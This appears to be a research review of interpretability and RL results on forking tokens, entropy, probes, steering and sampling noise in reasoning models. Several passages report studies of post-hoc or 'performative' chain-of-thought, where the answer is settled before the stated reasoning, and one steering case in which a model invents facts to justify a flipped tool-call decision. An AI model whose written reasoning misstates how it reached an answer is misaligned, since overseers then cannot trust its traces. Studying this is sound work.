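At the first training step on Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. It is positive for likely tokens in correct responses and for unlikely tokens in wrong ones, and the highest values almost certainly belong to the unlikely tokens. For a token with a probability near 1, the first factor can't exceed the average surprise per token, which is usually well below 1 nat for such models. With eight responses per question, the advantage can't exceed about 2.6, so the product for such a token could hardly reach 5.65. An unlikely token in a wrong response can reach it because ln p has no lower limit. Part of the collapse would then come from training the model to avoid rare choices that happened to appear in failed attempts.

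*UloRL* (2025) instead attributes the fall in entropy to likely tokens in correct responses, which training continues to reinforce after the model has mastered them. Entropy rose on all three models tested when these tokens were excluded from training. The formula allows for both causes. The 80/20 mask also excludes most tokens that the model has mastered, because their entropy is low.

Cui and colleagues penalized changes only at the tokens with the highest products, which were 0.2% of tokens on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02% on Qwen2.5-32B. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 40.6% on the smaller model, compared with 38.6% under ordinary GRPO, and 52.2% on the larger one, compared with 45.8%. Entropy also stayed much higher, so the ceiling in their formula comes from the training method rather than the model itself.

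Higher entropy alone is not enough to improve accuracy, though. Cui and colleagues found that a general entropy bonus, at a well-chosen setting, kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

One reason may be that average token entropy doesn't measure the diversity of answers. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains one even choice between two methods that lead to different answers, and all the other tokens are certain. The average entropy is 0.0007 nats, yet over repeated attempts the answers split evenly. If another response contains 200 even choices between synonyms, its average entropy is 0.139 nats, 200 times higher, but every attempt gives the same answer. Entropy could therefore collapse because the model's wording has become more uniform, or stay high after the model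 has stopped using different methods.

### New options or new odds?

Akgül and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches the model to choose among solutions it could already produce. Most of the rank comparisons support this. At Meng and colleagues' high-divergence positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's three most likely more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Akgül and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than their trained versions.

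This is likely because training can't directly reinforce a token the model never samples. If a useful token has a probability of one in 10,000 at some position, the chance that it appears there in any of 16 responses is about 0.16%. Such a token can still become more likely if learning from other problems carries over, or if earlier training steps have already made it less rare.

Akgül and colleagues tested their view by training on a fixed set of responses, 20 from the base model for each of 50 problems. At high-entropy tokens, they raised the probability of the tokens in correct responses and lowered the probability of those in wrong ones, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, compared with 41.0% for SimpleRL and 48.5% for a PPO-trained version. They call the method RL-free, but it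 weights responses by the same group-normalized advantage as GRPO, so it is close to reinforcement learning on that fixed set. Because the base model wrote the responses, the result is good evidence that changing the odds of options the model already had can produce gains of this size.

It may not be enough for larger gains. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B reached 11.7% on AIME 2024, while the DAPO version that Meng and colleagues tested reached 44.8%. The base model scored 1.7% in one evaluation and 8.2% in the other, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide. DAPO also promoted tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.01. These became the trained model's first choice at about 5% of its high-divergence positions, compared with almost none for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare promotions may be important to the improvement. Testing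 this would mean swapping only those tokens into the base model's responses, then swapping all the others.

How new a choice looks also depends on which model wrote the text used for the comparison. Akgül and colleagues use the base model's responses, which may never reach the situations where the trained model has learned to do something different. Meng and colleagues use the trained model's responses, so the base model is given prefixes it might not have generated. If a prefix already contains the start of a check on an earlier result, the base model may assign a fairly high probability to the next step of the check, even if it would rarely have started one.

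A solution can also be new to the base model even if each of its tokens was among that model's top choices. If training doubles the probability of each of 38 tokens, a response containing all of them becomes about 275 billion times more likely, so the base model may never have produced that response. But it may often have produced the same solution in other words.

Reinforcement learning can also remove forks. In the earlier example, two methods with success rates of 90% and 30% were equally likely. If training raises the probability of the better method to 99%, the forking value falls from 0.09 to 0.0036, and the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.056 nats. The choice of method still affects success just as much, but the position no longer has high entropy. Training doesn't consistently favor one synonym over another, so the entropy at those positions can remain. The high-entropy tokens of a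 well-trained model could therefore include fewer real forks than those of its base model. Zhao and colleagues' noisy estimates are consistent with this, since high-entropy tokens held less of the forking value on the post-trained Qwen3-8B than on its base model. Measuring forking value at the same positions before and after training would show whether training removes forks in this way.

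## Is the decision already in the model's activations before the token appears?

Entropy and resampling show which tokens and answers a model is likely to produce, but not whether the model's internal computation already favored one of them before it appeared in the text. To find out, researchers study the model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute at every token. They use probes to predict something from the activations and steering to change them.

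### Probes and steering

A linear probe gives each number in an activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a prediction. To look for an early decision, researchers record the activation at one position, such as the last token of the prompt, for hundreds of questions. They fit the weights to the model's final answers on some of the questions and test the probe on the others. For yes-or-no answers, a simple choice of weights is the difference between two average activations:

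w = μ_yes − μ_no

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use it. The probe may also be picking up features of the prompt that correlate with one answer, so a careful study also trains a classifier on the text alone. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the information may be at another position or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

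Steering adds a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

If adding the vector changes the answer more often than adding a random vector of the same length does, the direction can influence the answer. But the model may not rely on that direction when nothing is added. In all three steering studies discussed here, the researchers also kept adding the vector throughout the reasoning, so it could have changed the outcome at any point. A stricter test of early commitment would change only the activation at the last token before the reasoning starts.

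### Odds and settled choices

The activations at the end of a prompt are the same in every run, because the sampler hasn't drawn anything yet. If a model answers "yes" in six runs out of ten, those activations can't be used to predict which answer a particular run will give. At most, they contain the probability of each answer. The choice is settled at that point only if the probability of "yes" is close to 0 or 1.

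A probe can score well on choices that aren't settled. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that outputs exactly these probabilities has an AUROC of 0.90. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its AUROC is still 0.83. But an AUROC of 0.99 before any reasoning is possible only if one answer is much more likely than the other on nearly every question.

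An answer can be almost certain before the first token even if the model hasn't worked it out yet. For example, a model that multiplies 37 by 46 step by step may write 1702 in nearly every run, but that number may not be in its activations until it has done most of the multiplication.

Some probes predict whether a model will solve a problem, not which answer it will give. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this from activations before generation, and *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does it from the first few reasoning tokens, even after balancing the problems for difficulty. A model can be likely to fail without having settled on a particular wrong answer.

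Researchers need the outcome distribution to tell whether a choice is already settled or only probable, and they estimate that distribution by resampling. Only one of the studies discussed here measured it.

### Predicting the outcome distribution

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied Forking Paths Analysis to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They prompted the model to think step by step on ten multiple-choice algebra problems from AQuA. They trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from the activation at each token of a response, then tested it on held-out tokens. They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

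The outcome also depends on what the text already contains, and any capable model can represent that. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, reading the same text:

| Basis for the prediction | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations (layer 8) | 0.19 |
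| Llama's own activations (layer 8) | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement over the simple baselines can also be obtained from Gemma's activations, so that part doesn't depend on information found only in Llama's. Some of the improvement may also come from how the researchers split the data. The held-out tokens seem to come from the same responses as the training tokens, and the outcome distribution often changes little over long stretches of a response, so a probe could do well by identifying the response and the token's rough position in it.

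Both probes could use that shortcut, so it doesn't explain why Llama's activations did better than Gemma's. The remaining gap of 0.08 may reflect information about how Llama itself would continue. It could also arise because Gemma is smaller and divides text into tokens differently. With only ten problems, the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that a model's activations contain its own odds.

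The probe may have had little uncertainty to predict. If the probes distinguished five answer options and the divergence is in nats, the figure of 1.53 for equal probabilities implies that the outcome distributions had an average entropy of only about 0.08 nats, so Llama was almost certain of its answer at most positions. The probe also predicts only the overall distribution, not which next token leads to which answer, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the separate branches at a fork.

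### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues also tested whether they could steer Llama away from its answer. They chose four problems on which the most common answer came up in only four to six of ten attempts.

In one problem, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the question is what the profit or loss would be at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. Llama calculates the cost correctly but then writes "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the outcome distribution shifts sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss".

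To make a steering vector for "3% profit", the researchers compared 500 responses that ended in that answer with 500 that didn't. For each position, they added the vector from there onwards and sampled ten continuations. Steering success is the share that reached "3% profit", minus the share that would have reached it without steering. Steering success was fairly high until the word "loss", then fell almost to zero.

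Across the positions in this response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the unsteered probability of "3% profit", with both on logarithmic scales. The correlation averaged 0.64 over the four problems. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain.

However, the correlation is with the probability of the target answer, which is different from uncertainty. If a model is already certain of "3% profit", that answer's probability is high, but steering can't raise it further. We would also expect a correlation with probability if the steering vector always pushed with the same strength. Suppose it always multiplies the odds of the target answer by ten. A probability of 50% then rises by 41 percentage points, one of 1% by 8 points, and one of 0.1% by less than a point. Steering would have less effect after "loss" because "3% profit" had become improbable,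 even if nothing else in the network had changed.

Each correlation also comes from a single response whose outcome shifts abruptly. The points before and after the shift form two groups, which is enough to produce a correlation even if the two quantities are unrelated within each group. And the vector may not represent a plan. The researchers took it from the position that best separated the two sets of responses. That position was near the end, where the text probably already contained the answer.

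The example is still good evidence against an early decision in this response. Before "loss", many continuations reached the correct answer, so the activations had not yet committed the model to "3% loss".

### Choices that are lopsided from the start

Evidence for early commitment comes mostly from easier choices. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, user requests and descriptions of software tools. The model could call a tool or reply in text. Linear probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted which it would do, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth.

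The probe's predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% accuracy by the end. Its prediction before reasoning matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases.

The prompt alone may explain much of this success. One of the benchmarks, BFCL, combines requests that the available tools can handle with a separate collection of requests they can't. A probe could do well by detecting the mismatch, or even just which collection a request came from. The paper's main results include no text-only baseline to rule this out.

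In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on yes-or-no questions. They trained a probe on 500 questions per task to predict the model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning, then tested it on another 500. On whether a statement contains an anachronism and whether a social interaction is acceptable, the probe's AUROC was between 0.988 and 1.000 for every model. By the argument above, one answer must have been much more likely than the other on nearly all of these questions before the model wrote any reasoning.

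The models also usually gave the same answer without the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the reasoning can still change an answer that was almost certain at the start, according to a probe. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with an incorrect version, more than half of the answers changed for every model.

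Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. When Qwen3-4B had to choose one tool from a list, it gave the same answer before any reasoning and at every later interruption in 97.7% of cases.

On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since almost a third of the cases were tool choices.

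A forced answer is also a poor measure of commitment. If the model's preference for B rises from 51% to 99%, its forced answer stays the same, although the choice has gone from open to nearly settled. The last change in the forced answer can be identified only in hindsight, and the reasoning after it may have included checks that could have overturned the answer but happened to confirm it.

### Can steering change these choices?

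Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. They give an overall range of 7% to 79% for the share of decisions that flipped. With the strongest vectors and reasoning switched on, the figures were as follows, from 100 cases in each direction:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
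| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

In one case, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it can't play the song. With steering, it generates reasons to set the volume to 100 and decides to do so. Two other language models, used as judges, often found that the steered reasoning contained invented facts or intentions that supported the new decision.

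These results don't show that the decision came before the reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, the same vectors flipped only 18% to 29% of decisions with reasoning switched off. If the reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made, switching it off should have made little difference. The larger effect with reasoning suggests that the vectors work partly by changing what the model writes, which then changes the decision.

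Steering also seems to have mostly flipped decisions that were already uncertain, as one would expect from Zur and colleagues' results. In all eight comparisons, the unsteered reasoning was longer in cases that flipped than in cases that resisted, for example 537 tokens against 208 when the researchers suppressed tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. This interpretation assumes that models reason for longer when a choice is less clear.

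Cox and colleagues' vectors flipped more answers than random vectors of the same length at right angles to them, in every combination of model and task. The random vectors also flipped many answers in the smaller models, with flip rates levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. In a reasoning model, neither kind of vector flipped many answers.

### Answers that stay open

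Early predictions are much less accurate on harder tasks. For questions about whether a conclusion follows from several premises, Cox and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task, raising the accuracy of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from 65.4% to 89.6%.

Datta and colleagues found a similar contrast. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, Qwen3-4B's forced answer stayed the same throughout in only 19.4% of cases, compared with 58.6% on multiple-choice exam questions. Stopping the reasoning almost immediately lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the mathematics problems and 15 on the exam questions.

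On problems from the 2026 AIME, only about 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed. But few of the problems met the researchers' requirement that the answer be a single token, and the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of 11.

A stable answer can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of cases, but overall accuracy was only 5.2%, so at least 87% of those unchanging answers were wrong.

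Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, their probes could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the probes started near chance and improved gradually.

A third model that read the reasoning took much longer to identify the answer on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", because the model writing it seems to have its answer already while writing as if it were still working it out. But they told the reading model to name an answer only if the text so far indicated one. If it could have answered from its own knowledge, it would probably have gotten many of these questions right immediately, so the gap doesn't measure how much the activations contain beyond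 the text.

These predictions also depended on the type of probe. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance, while attention probes, which learn to combine the activations from all tokens so far, succeeded. If the researchers had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that neither model's activations encoded the answer yet.

The strongest evidence for a late decision comes from Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*. They had Qwen3-8B read part of a conversation between several people and decide whether to join in or stay silent. These are the AUROCs of linear probes for the decision, from 196 examples:

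| Where the researchers probed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Classifier using only the words of the conversation | 0.631 |

For three quarters of the trace, the probes did hardly better than the text-only classifier. They scored high at the end, but by then the model has probably written its conclusion, so the probes may be detecting what is already in the text. Comparing them with the text-only classifier can't rule this out, because that classifier had seen the conversation but not the reasoning.

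Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. In that version, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. The next token at that position is the decision, so the network must already have computed it. This result confirms that the method can find a decision where one exists. It doesn't show when the original model would have decided, because the fine-tuned version has different weights.

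Other results in the same paper suggest that one decision may have been much more likely than the other long before a probe could detect it. During reinforcement learning at a temperature of 0.8, the model answered each prompt eight times, and in about 15 of every 16 groups all eight responses got the same reward. With a reward for correctness and only two possible decisions, this usually means that all eight made the same decision. If the prompts used for probing were similar, the decision was usually predictable in principle before the reasoning began, even though the probes couldn't predict it. As in the example of multiplying 37 by 46, the result may have been nearly certain, but the model still had to compute it. Unanimity depended on the sampling settings, and at a temperature of 1 with 16 responses per prompt, only about 3 groups in 16 were unanimous.

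Reasoning written before the probes could detect a decision also affected the outcome. Keeping the first half of a trace brought the decision closer to the original than replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length did. The effect was modest but statistically reliable.

By contrast, the kind of help the conversation needed was easiest to read before the reasoning began. A probe could then distinguish five kinds, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, with 51% accuracy, compared with 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to 34% by the end of the reasoning. The early activations seem to encode the situation, and the decision becomes readable only later.

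Mendi and Bent limit their claim about late decisions to the short, reconstructed conversations they used for most probes. On full conversations, the probes detected a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

The results below, from before any reasoning, are ordered roughly from the most lopsided choices to the most open. The AUROCs and the shares of unchanged answers are on different scales.

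| Task | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging anachronisms or social acceptability | Cox and colleagues | AUROC 0.988–1.000 |
| Choosing one tool from a list | Datta and colleagues | Answer never changes in 97.7% of cases |
| Calling a tool or replying in text | Esakkiraja and colleagues | AUROC above 0.90 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | Cox and colleagues | AUROC 0.808–0.961 |
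| Answering multiple-choice exam questions | Datta and colleagues | Answer never changes in 58.6% of cases |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Cox and colleagues | AUROC 0.688–0.878 |
| Deciding when to speak | Mendi and Bent | AUROC 0.664 |
| Solving mathematics problems | Datta and colleagues | Answer never changes in 19.4% of cases |

Models tend to take longest to settle on an answer in mathematics problems. The strong evidence that they commit early on tool calls and simple judgements may therefore have little relevance to the mathematical traces in which Wang and colleagues found their forking tokens.

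### Does "wait" follow a change inside the network?

All of these probes predict a final answer or action, rather than whether the model is about to change course, which is the decision that "wait" seems to mark. The closest evidence comes from Boppana and colleagues, who used a language model to find where DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS went back over a step, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. These turns occurred almost only in responses where the probe's predicted answer changed a great deal.

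This suggests that the turns usually reflect real uncertainty about the answer. It is less clear whether they mark the moment when the predicted answer changes, because the researchers found inconsistent results when they compared the timing within a response. A word like "wait" may therefore help identify responses where the model is uncertain, without showing where it settles on an answer.

A more direct test would train a probe to predict, several tokens before a possible "wait", whether the model will recheck its work. The probe would have to outperform a classifier given only the text up to that point, since a strange result in the text is already a good reason to expect a check. Researchers would also need to resample continuations from the same position. If the model rechecked its work in half of them, a probe at that position could at best predict a 50% chance of a recheck.

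### Planning a word ahead

Some evidence suggests that a model can prepare a particular word well before writing it. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Anthropic traced circuits inside its model Claude and found that the model plans rhyme words before completing a line of poetry. They also cite a 2023 study in which a single activation contained enough information to predict several later tokens.

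If a model plans this way, its high-entropy tokens would not mark the choice that matters. Suppose it has prepared the last word of a line and can lead up to it in several ways. The words in the middle could then have high entropy because the wording is still open, even though none of them changes the ending. The last word could have low entropy because the rest of the line leads to it. Someone looking for the decision at high-entropy tokens would therefore miss the choice of rhyme.

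A reasoning trace could work the same way if the model prepared a result or a method and then chose among several ways of introducing it. But rhyme gives a poem an unusually clear target at a known position, while a mathematics problem often has no such target until the model has done some of the work.

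## Is the choice at a fork made by the model or by the sampling step?

A model can have a result prepared and still give similar probabilities to several ways of introducing it. The high-entropy tokens would then be choices of wording. This doesn't explain a high-entropy token that changes the result, because the sampler draws the token after the network has computed its probabilities.

### Before the draw

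A network's activations depend only on the prefix. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes current models as stateless, meaning that they keep no internal memory from one token to the next. Software saves earlier activations only to avoid recomputing them. So any plan a model has before it writes a token must be in activations that the network would recompute from the same text.

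Chatzi and colleagues write each step of generation as two functions:

D = f(prefix)

token = g(D, U)

Here f is the network, D is the next-token probabilities, g is the sampler, and U is the sampler's random noise. U is independent of everything that came before it, so the activations contain no information about it.

Two runs with the same prefix have the same activations, so no probe could distinguish them before the next token is sampled, even if they then draw different tokens and reach different answers.

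In the earlier resampling example, the answer was 12 in 90% of continuations from the token with probability 0.7, but in only 20% of those from the token with probability 0.3. If the model had already settled on 12, either the second token would have been very unlikely or the continuations from it would also have ended in 12. Neither was true, so the model had not settled on 12.

If the model made the decision earlier, entropy should be low when only one token can carry it out. When several tokens can, entropy may be high, but they should all lead to the same outcome.

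The argument applies only to what differs between the branches. Just before Bigelow and colleagues' model wrote "Mia", its activations may already have determined that it would name an actress, though not which one. They could also contain information about where each branch leads and how likely it is. The argument is weaker when one branch is much more likely than the others, because a network that gives a branch a probability of 95% has nearly determined the outcome.

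### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding has no random draw, so the network alone determines the branch. High entropy then means only that other tokens came close to being the top choice, or that many unlikely tokens shared the remaining probability. In Bigelow and colleagues' physics example, "9" was more probable than "8", so greedy decoding writes 9.8 every time. The digit is still a fork, because sampling would often produce the other branch.

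Greedy decoding has no random draw, but rounding can still change which token is chosen. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that this order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. A user's greedy response can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

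To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This difference was one of wording, since Queens is part of New York City. When the company changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

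*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a near-tie between two tokens. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, on a different hardware or batch set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The entropy was about 0.94 nats both times. The probabilities in the first run imply that the two tokens' scores differed by 0.125. In the 16-bit format the researchers used, that is exactly one rounding step for scores between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step may have decided which word the model wrote.

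These small differences can affect whole solutions. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the 16-bit format, over 90% of its responses to MATH500 problems diverged, compared with 2.2% in a more precise 32-bit format. The standard deviation of its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 was 9.15 percentage points in the 16-bit format and zero in the 32-bit format. If a fair coin toss decided whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so rounding made the results vary about as much as random sampling could.

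This doesn't show that the tokens where the responses first diverged were forks in Bigelow's sense. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation from each token, and two continuations can end in different answers even if resampling after each token would give the same outcome distribution.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) uses the term "background temperature", from another 2026 paper, for the randomness that rounding still causes at temperature 0. The network determines the token when it clearly favors one, but at a near-tie this randomness can change which token appears, so the token is weak evidence of what the model preferred.

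### Seeds, synonyms and detours

A random seed is a number that sets the sequence of "random" numbers the sampler uses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a fixed seed makes sampling reproducible as long as the model, input, sampling method and numerical conditions also stay the same. The whole response is then determined in advance, which might suggest that the model has already made its choices.

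However, the seed is not an input to the network. Suppose the sampler writes "12" if its random number is below 0.6 and "7" otherwise, and the seed produces 0.73. Every repeat of the run with that seed will give "7". Another seed could give the same tokens up to this point and then produce 0.23, in which case the sampler would write "12" from the same activations. The argument about forks requires only that the network has no access to the number that selects the branch, not that the number is truly random.

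The sampling step matters less when it chooses between two synonyms that lead to the same equation. The sampler picks the word, but the model may have determined the equation long before.

A token can also change the reasoning without changing the answer. In the problem about binary digits, the model wrote "Wait, is that always the case?" and then repeated its answer of 20. If it would have answered 20 in 95% of continuations whether or not it wrote "Wait", the draw determined whether the text questioned the answer but had no effect on the answer itself. The same token can be a fork for one outcome and make no difference to another, so any claim that a draw made a decision has to specify the outcome. The experiments on removed sentences showed that a difference in the next few words often doesn't last.

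### Repeating a run with the same noise

Resampling shows what usually happens after a different token, but not what would have happened in one particular run, because each continuation uses new random draws. To find that out, Chatzi and colleagues developed a method that changes one token and regenerates the rest of the run with the original noise at every later position.

If the researchers reuse the same seed but feed the model the edited text as a new input, the random numbers no longer line up with the original run, because generation starts at a later position. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token.

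They also need a rule for how the sampler would use the same noise with different probabilities. They use a procedure called Gumbel-Max:

token = argmax (ln p + u)

The sampler adds a random number u to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. In the following example, token A has noise of 0.2 and token B has noise of 0.5:

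| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original run) | −0.31 | −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.19 | B |

The sampler can switch from A to B only if an edit earlier in the text makes B more likely relative to A. The repeated run therefore stays close to the original unless the edit changes the odds enough to switch a token.

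In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone and full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new sampling noise, the wording diverged after a few tokens. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, and the story diverged only when the captain sighted the island. She was then reunited with her lost love. Changing a name that seems irrelevant to the plot was enough to change the ending of this run.

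The new name may have slightly changed the odds at many later tokens until one draw came out differently, so a happy ending here doesn't mean that stories about Maeve end happily more often. To test that, one would have to resample many stories with each name.

A simple inequality connects the two methods. If 90% of continuations from one token end in 12 and only 20% of continuations from another do, switching the tokens must change the answer in at least 70% of runs with fixed noise. But if both tokens lead to 12 half of the time, switching them might change the answer in no runs or in many. Unlike resampling, fixed noise can therefore distinguish true synonyms from tokens that change the answer in individual runs without changing how often each answer occurs.

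Chatzi and colleagues also compared the methods on 2,000 chat prompts, changing one token in the first half of each response and, separately, one in the second half. On both models, the text after the change was closer to the original with fixed noise than with new noise. They measured how similar the wording was, so the result doesn't show how often a single token changes an answer. They suggest using the fixed-noise method to measure how much each part of a response contributes to its conclusion, but they didn't test it on reasoning traces.

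What would have happened after a different token also depends partly on how the sampler works. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain that two samplers can produce every token with the same probability and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. For example, if tokens A and B are equally likely, one sampler might choose A in every context when its random number is below 0.5, while another might choose A in some contexts and B in others for the same numbers. The network's probabilities don't determine which sampler gives the right answer.

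Gumbel-Max has its own bias. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such methods always raise the probability of the token that appeared in the original run. This makes sense if the context has barely changed, but a token that fitted the original branch may mean something different on the new one. The noise is also tied to token positions, so if the new branch needs one extra word, all the later noise applies to different parts of the sentence.

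### How much of the choice belongs to the network?

One could object that the sampler is part of the model. *Heads or Tails* (2025), for example, defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function. By this definition, the model chooses the branch. But the sampler still makes that choice after the network has computed its activations, using only the probabilities and a random number.

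A better objection is that the network sets the probabilities, and so rules out almost every token before the sampler picks one. An even spread over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.9 nats, while a fork between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. Much of this narrowing is grammatical, but the network also determines which methods or answers are available at a fork.

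Training can shift more of the choice to the network. If it raises the probability of the better of two methods from 50% to 99%, as in the earlier example, the network almost always determines which one the model uses. The sampler's share of the choice therefore depends on the odds, and is much larger at a 60/40 fork than at a 95/5 one.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that random sampling makes a model's output less predictable without making the model its author. This is part of a broader argument that language models can't be morally responsible because they have no intentions or commitments of their own, so it would apply equally to greedy decoding. Keshet also says that models use sampling only after training, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own responses during training, and the rewards change the odds of its later choices.

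The philosophy paper *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) compares sampling with the way people choose words. It argues that a speaker's possible wordings all express the same thought, whereas the tokens a model samples from need not. This describes a fork well, because the options there lead to different claims, but it fits poorly when the options are "thus" and "so".

The choice looks more like the model's own after the draw, because the sampled token becomes part of the prefix and the network computes everything that follows from it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives the example of a model that happens to sample the word "sentient" in a sentence about rutabagas. To continue plausibly, the model has to predict what else an author who believes rutabagas are sentient would say. A random draw can lead to a page of consistent argument, which a reader may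 take as evidence that the model held the belief from the start.

Bigelow and colleagues make this point by comparing a language model with a human speaker. A speaker who says "hole" instead of "hotel" would correct the word, while a model might change the story to fit it. They offer this as an interpretation and didn't test it. They add that people may also fork when they invent a story one sentence at a time or think out loud. A model with a hidden reasoning trace may be an exception, because the trace can give it a plan for its final answer, but the same question then arises about the tokens in the trace.

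Some draws are more like slips than others. Suppose the network gave "hotel" a probability of 99% and the sampler drew "hole". When the network processes the next token, it can still use its activations from before the draw, which contain much of the information behind those odds, so it could in principle treat "hole" as a slip. If the two words had been equally likely, the network would have had no intended word to go back to.

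Reasoning models can correct themselves, as in the AIME response whose chance of success rose to 0.80 after "But wait". This doesn't show that the model had meant to write something else, because it only has to recognize an arithmetic error to fix it. At an even fork, any commitment to one branch forms after the draw, when the network processes the chosen token. This fits Zur and colleagues' finding that steering towards "3% profit" had little effect once the word "loss" had appeared.

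### The temperature experiment

Apart from the training results, Wang and colleagues' main evidence that high-entropy tokens act as forks comes from changing how randomly the sampler chooses them. They used one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. They kept one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

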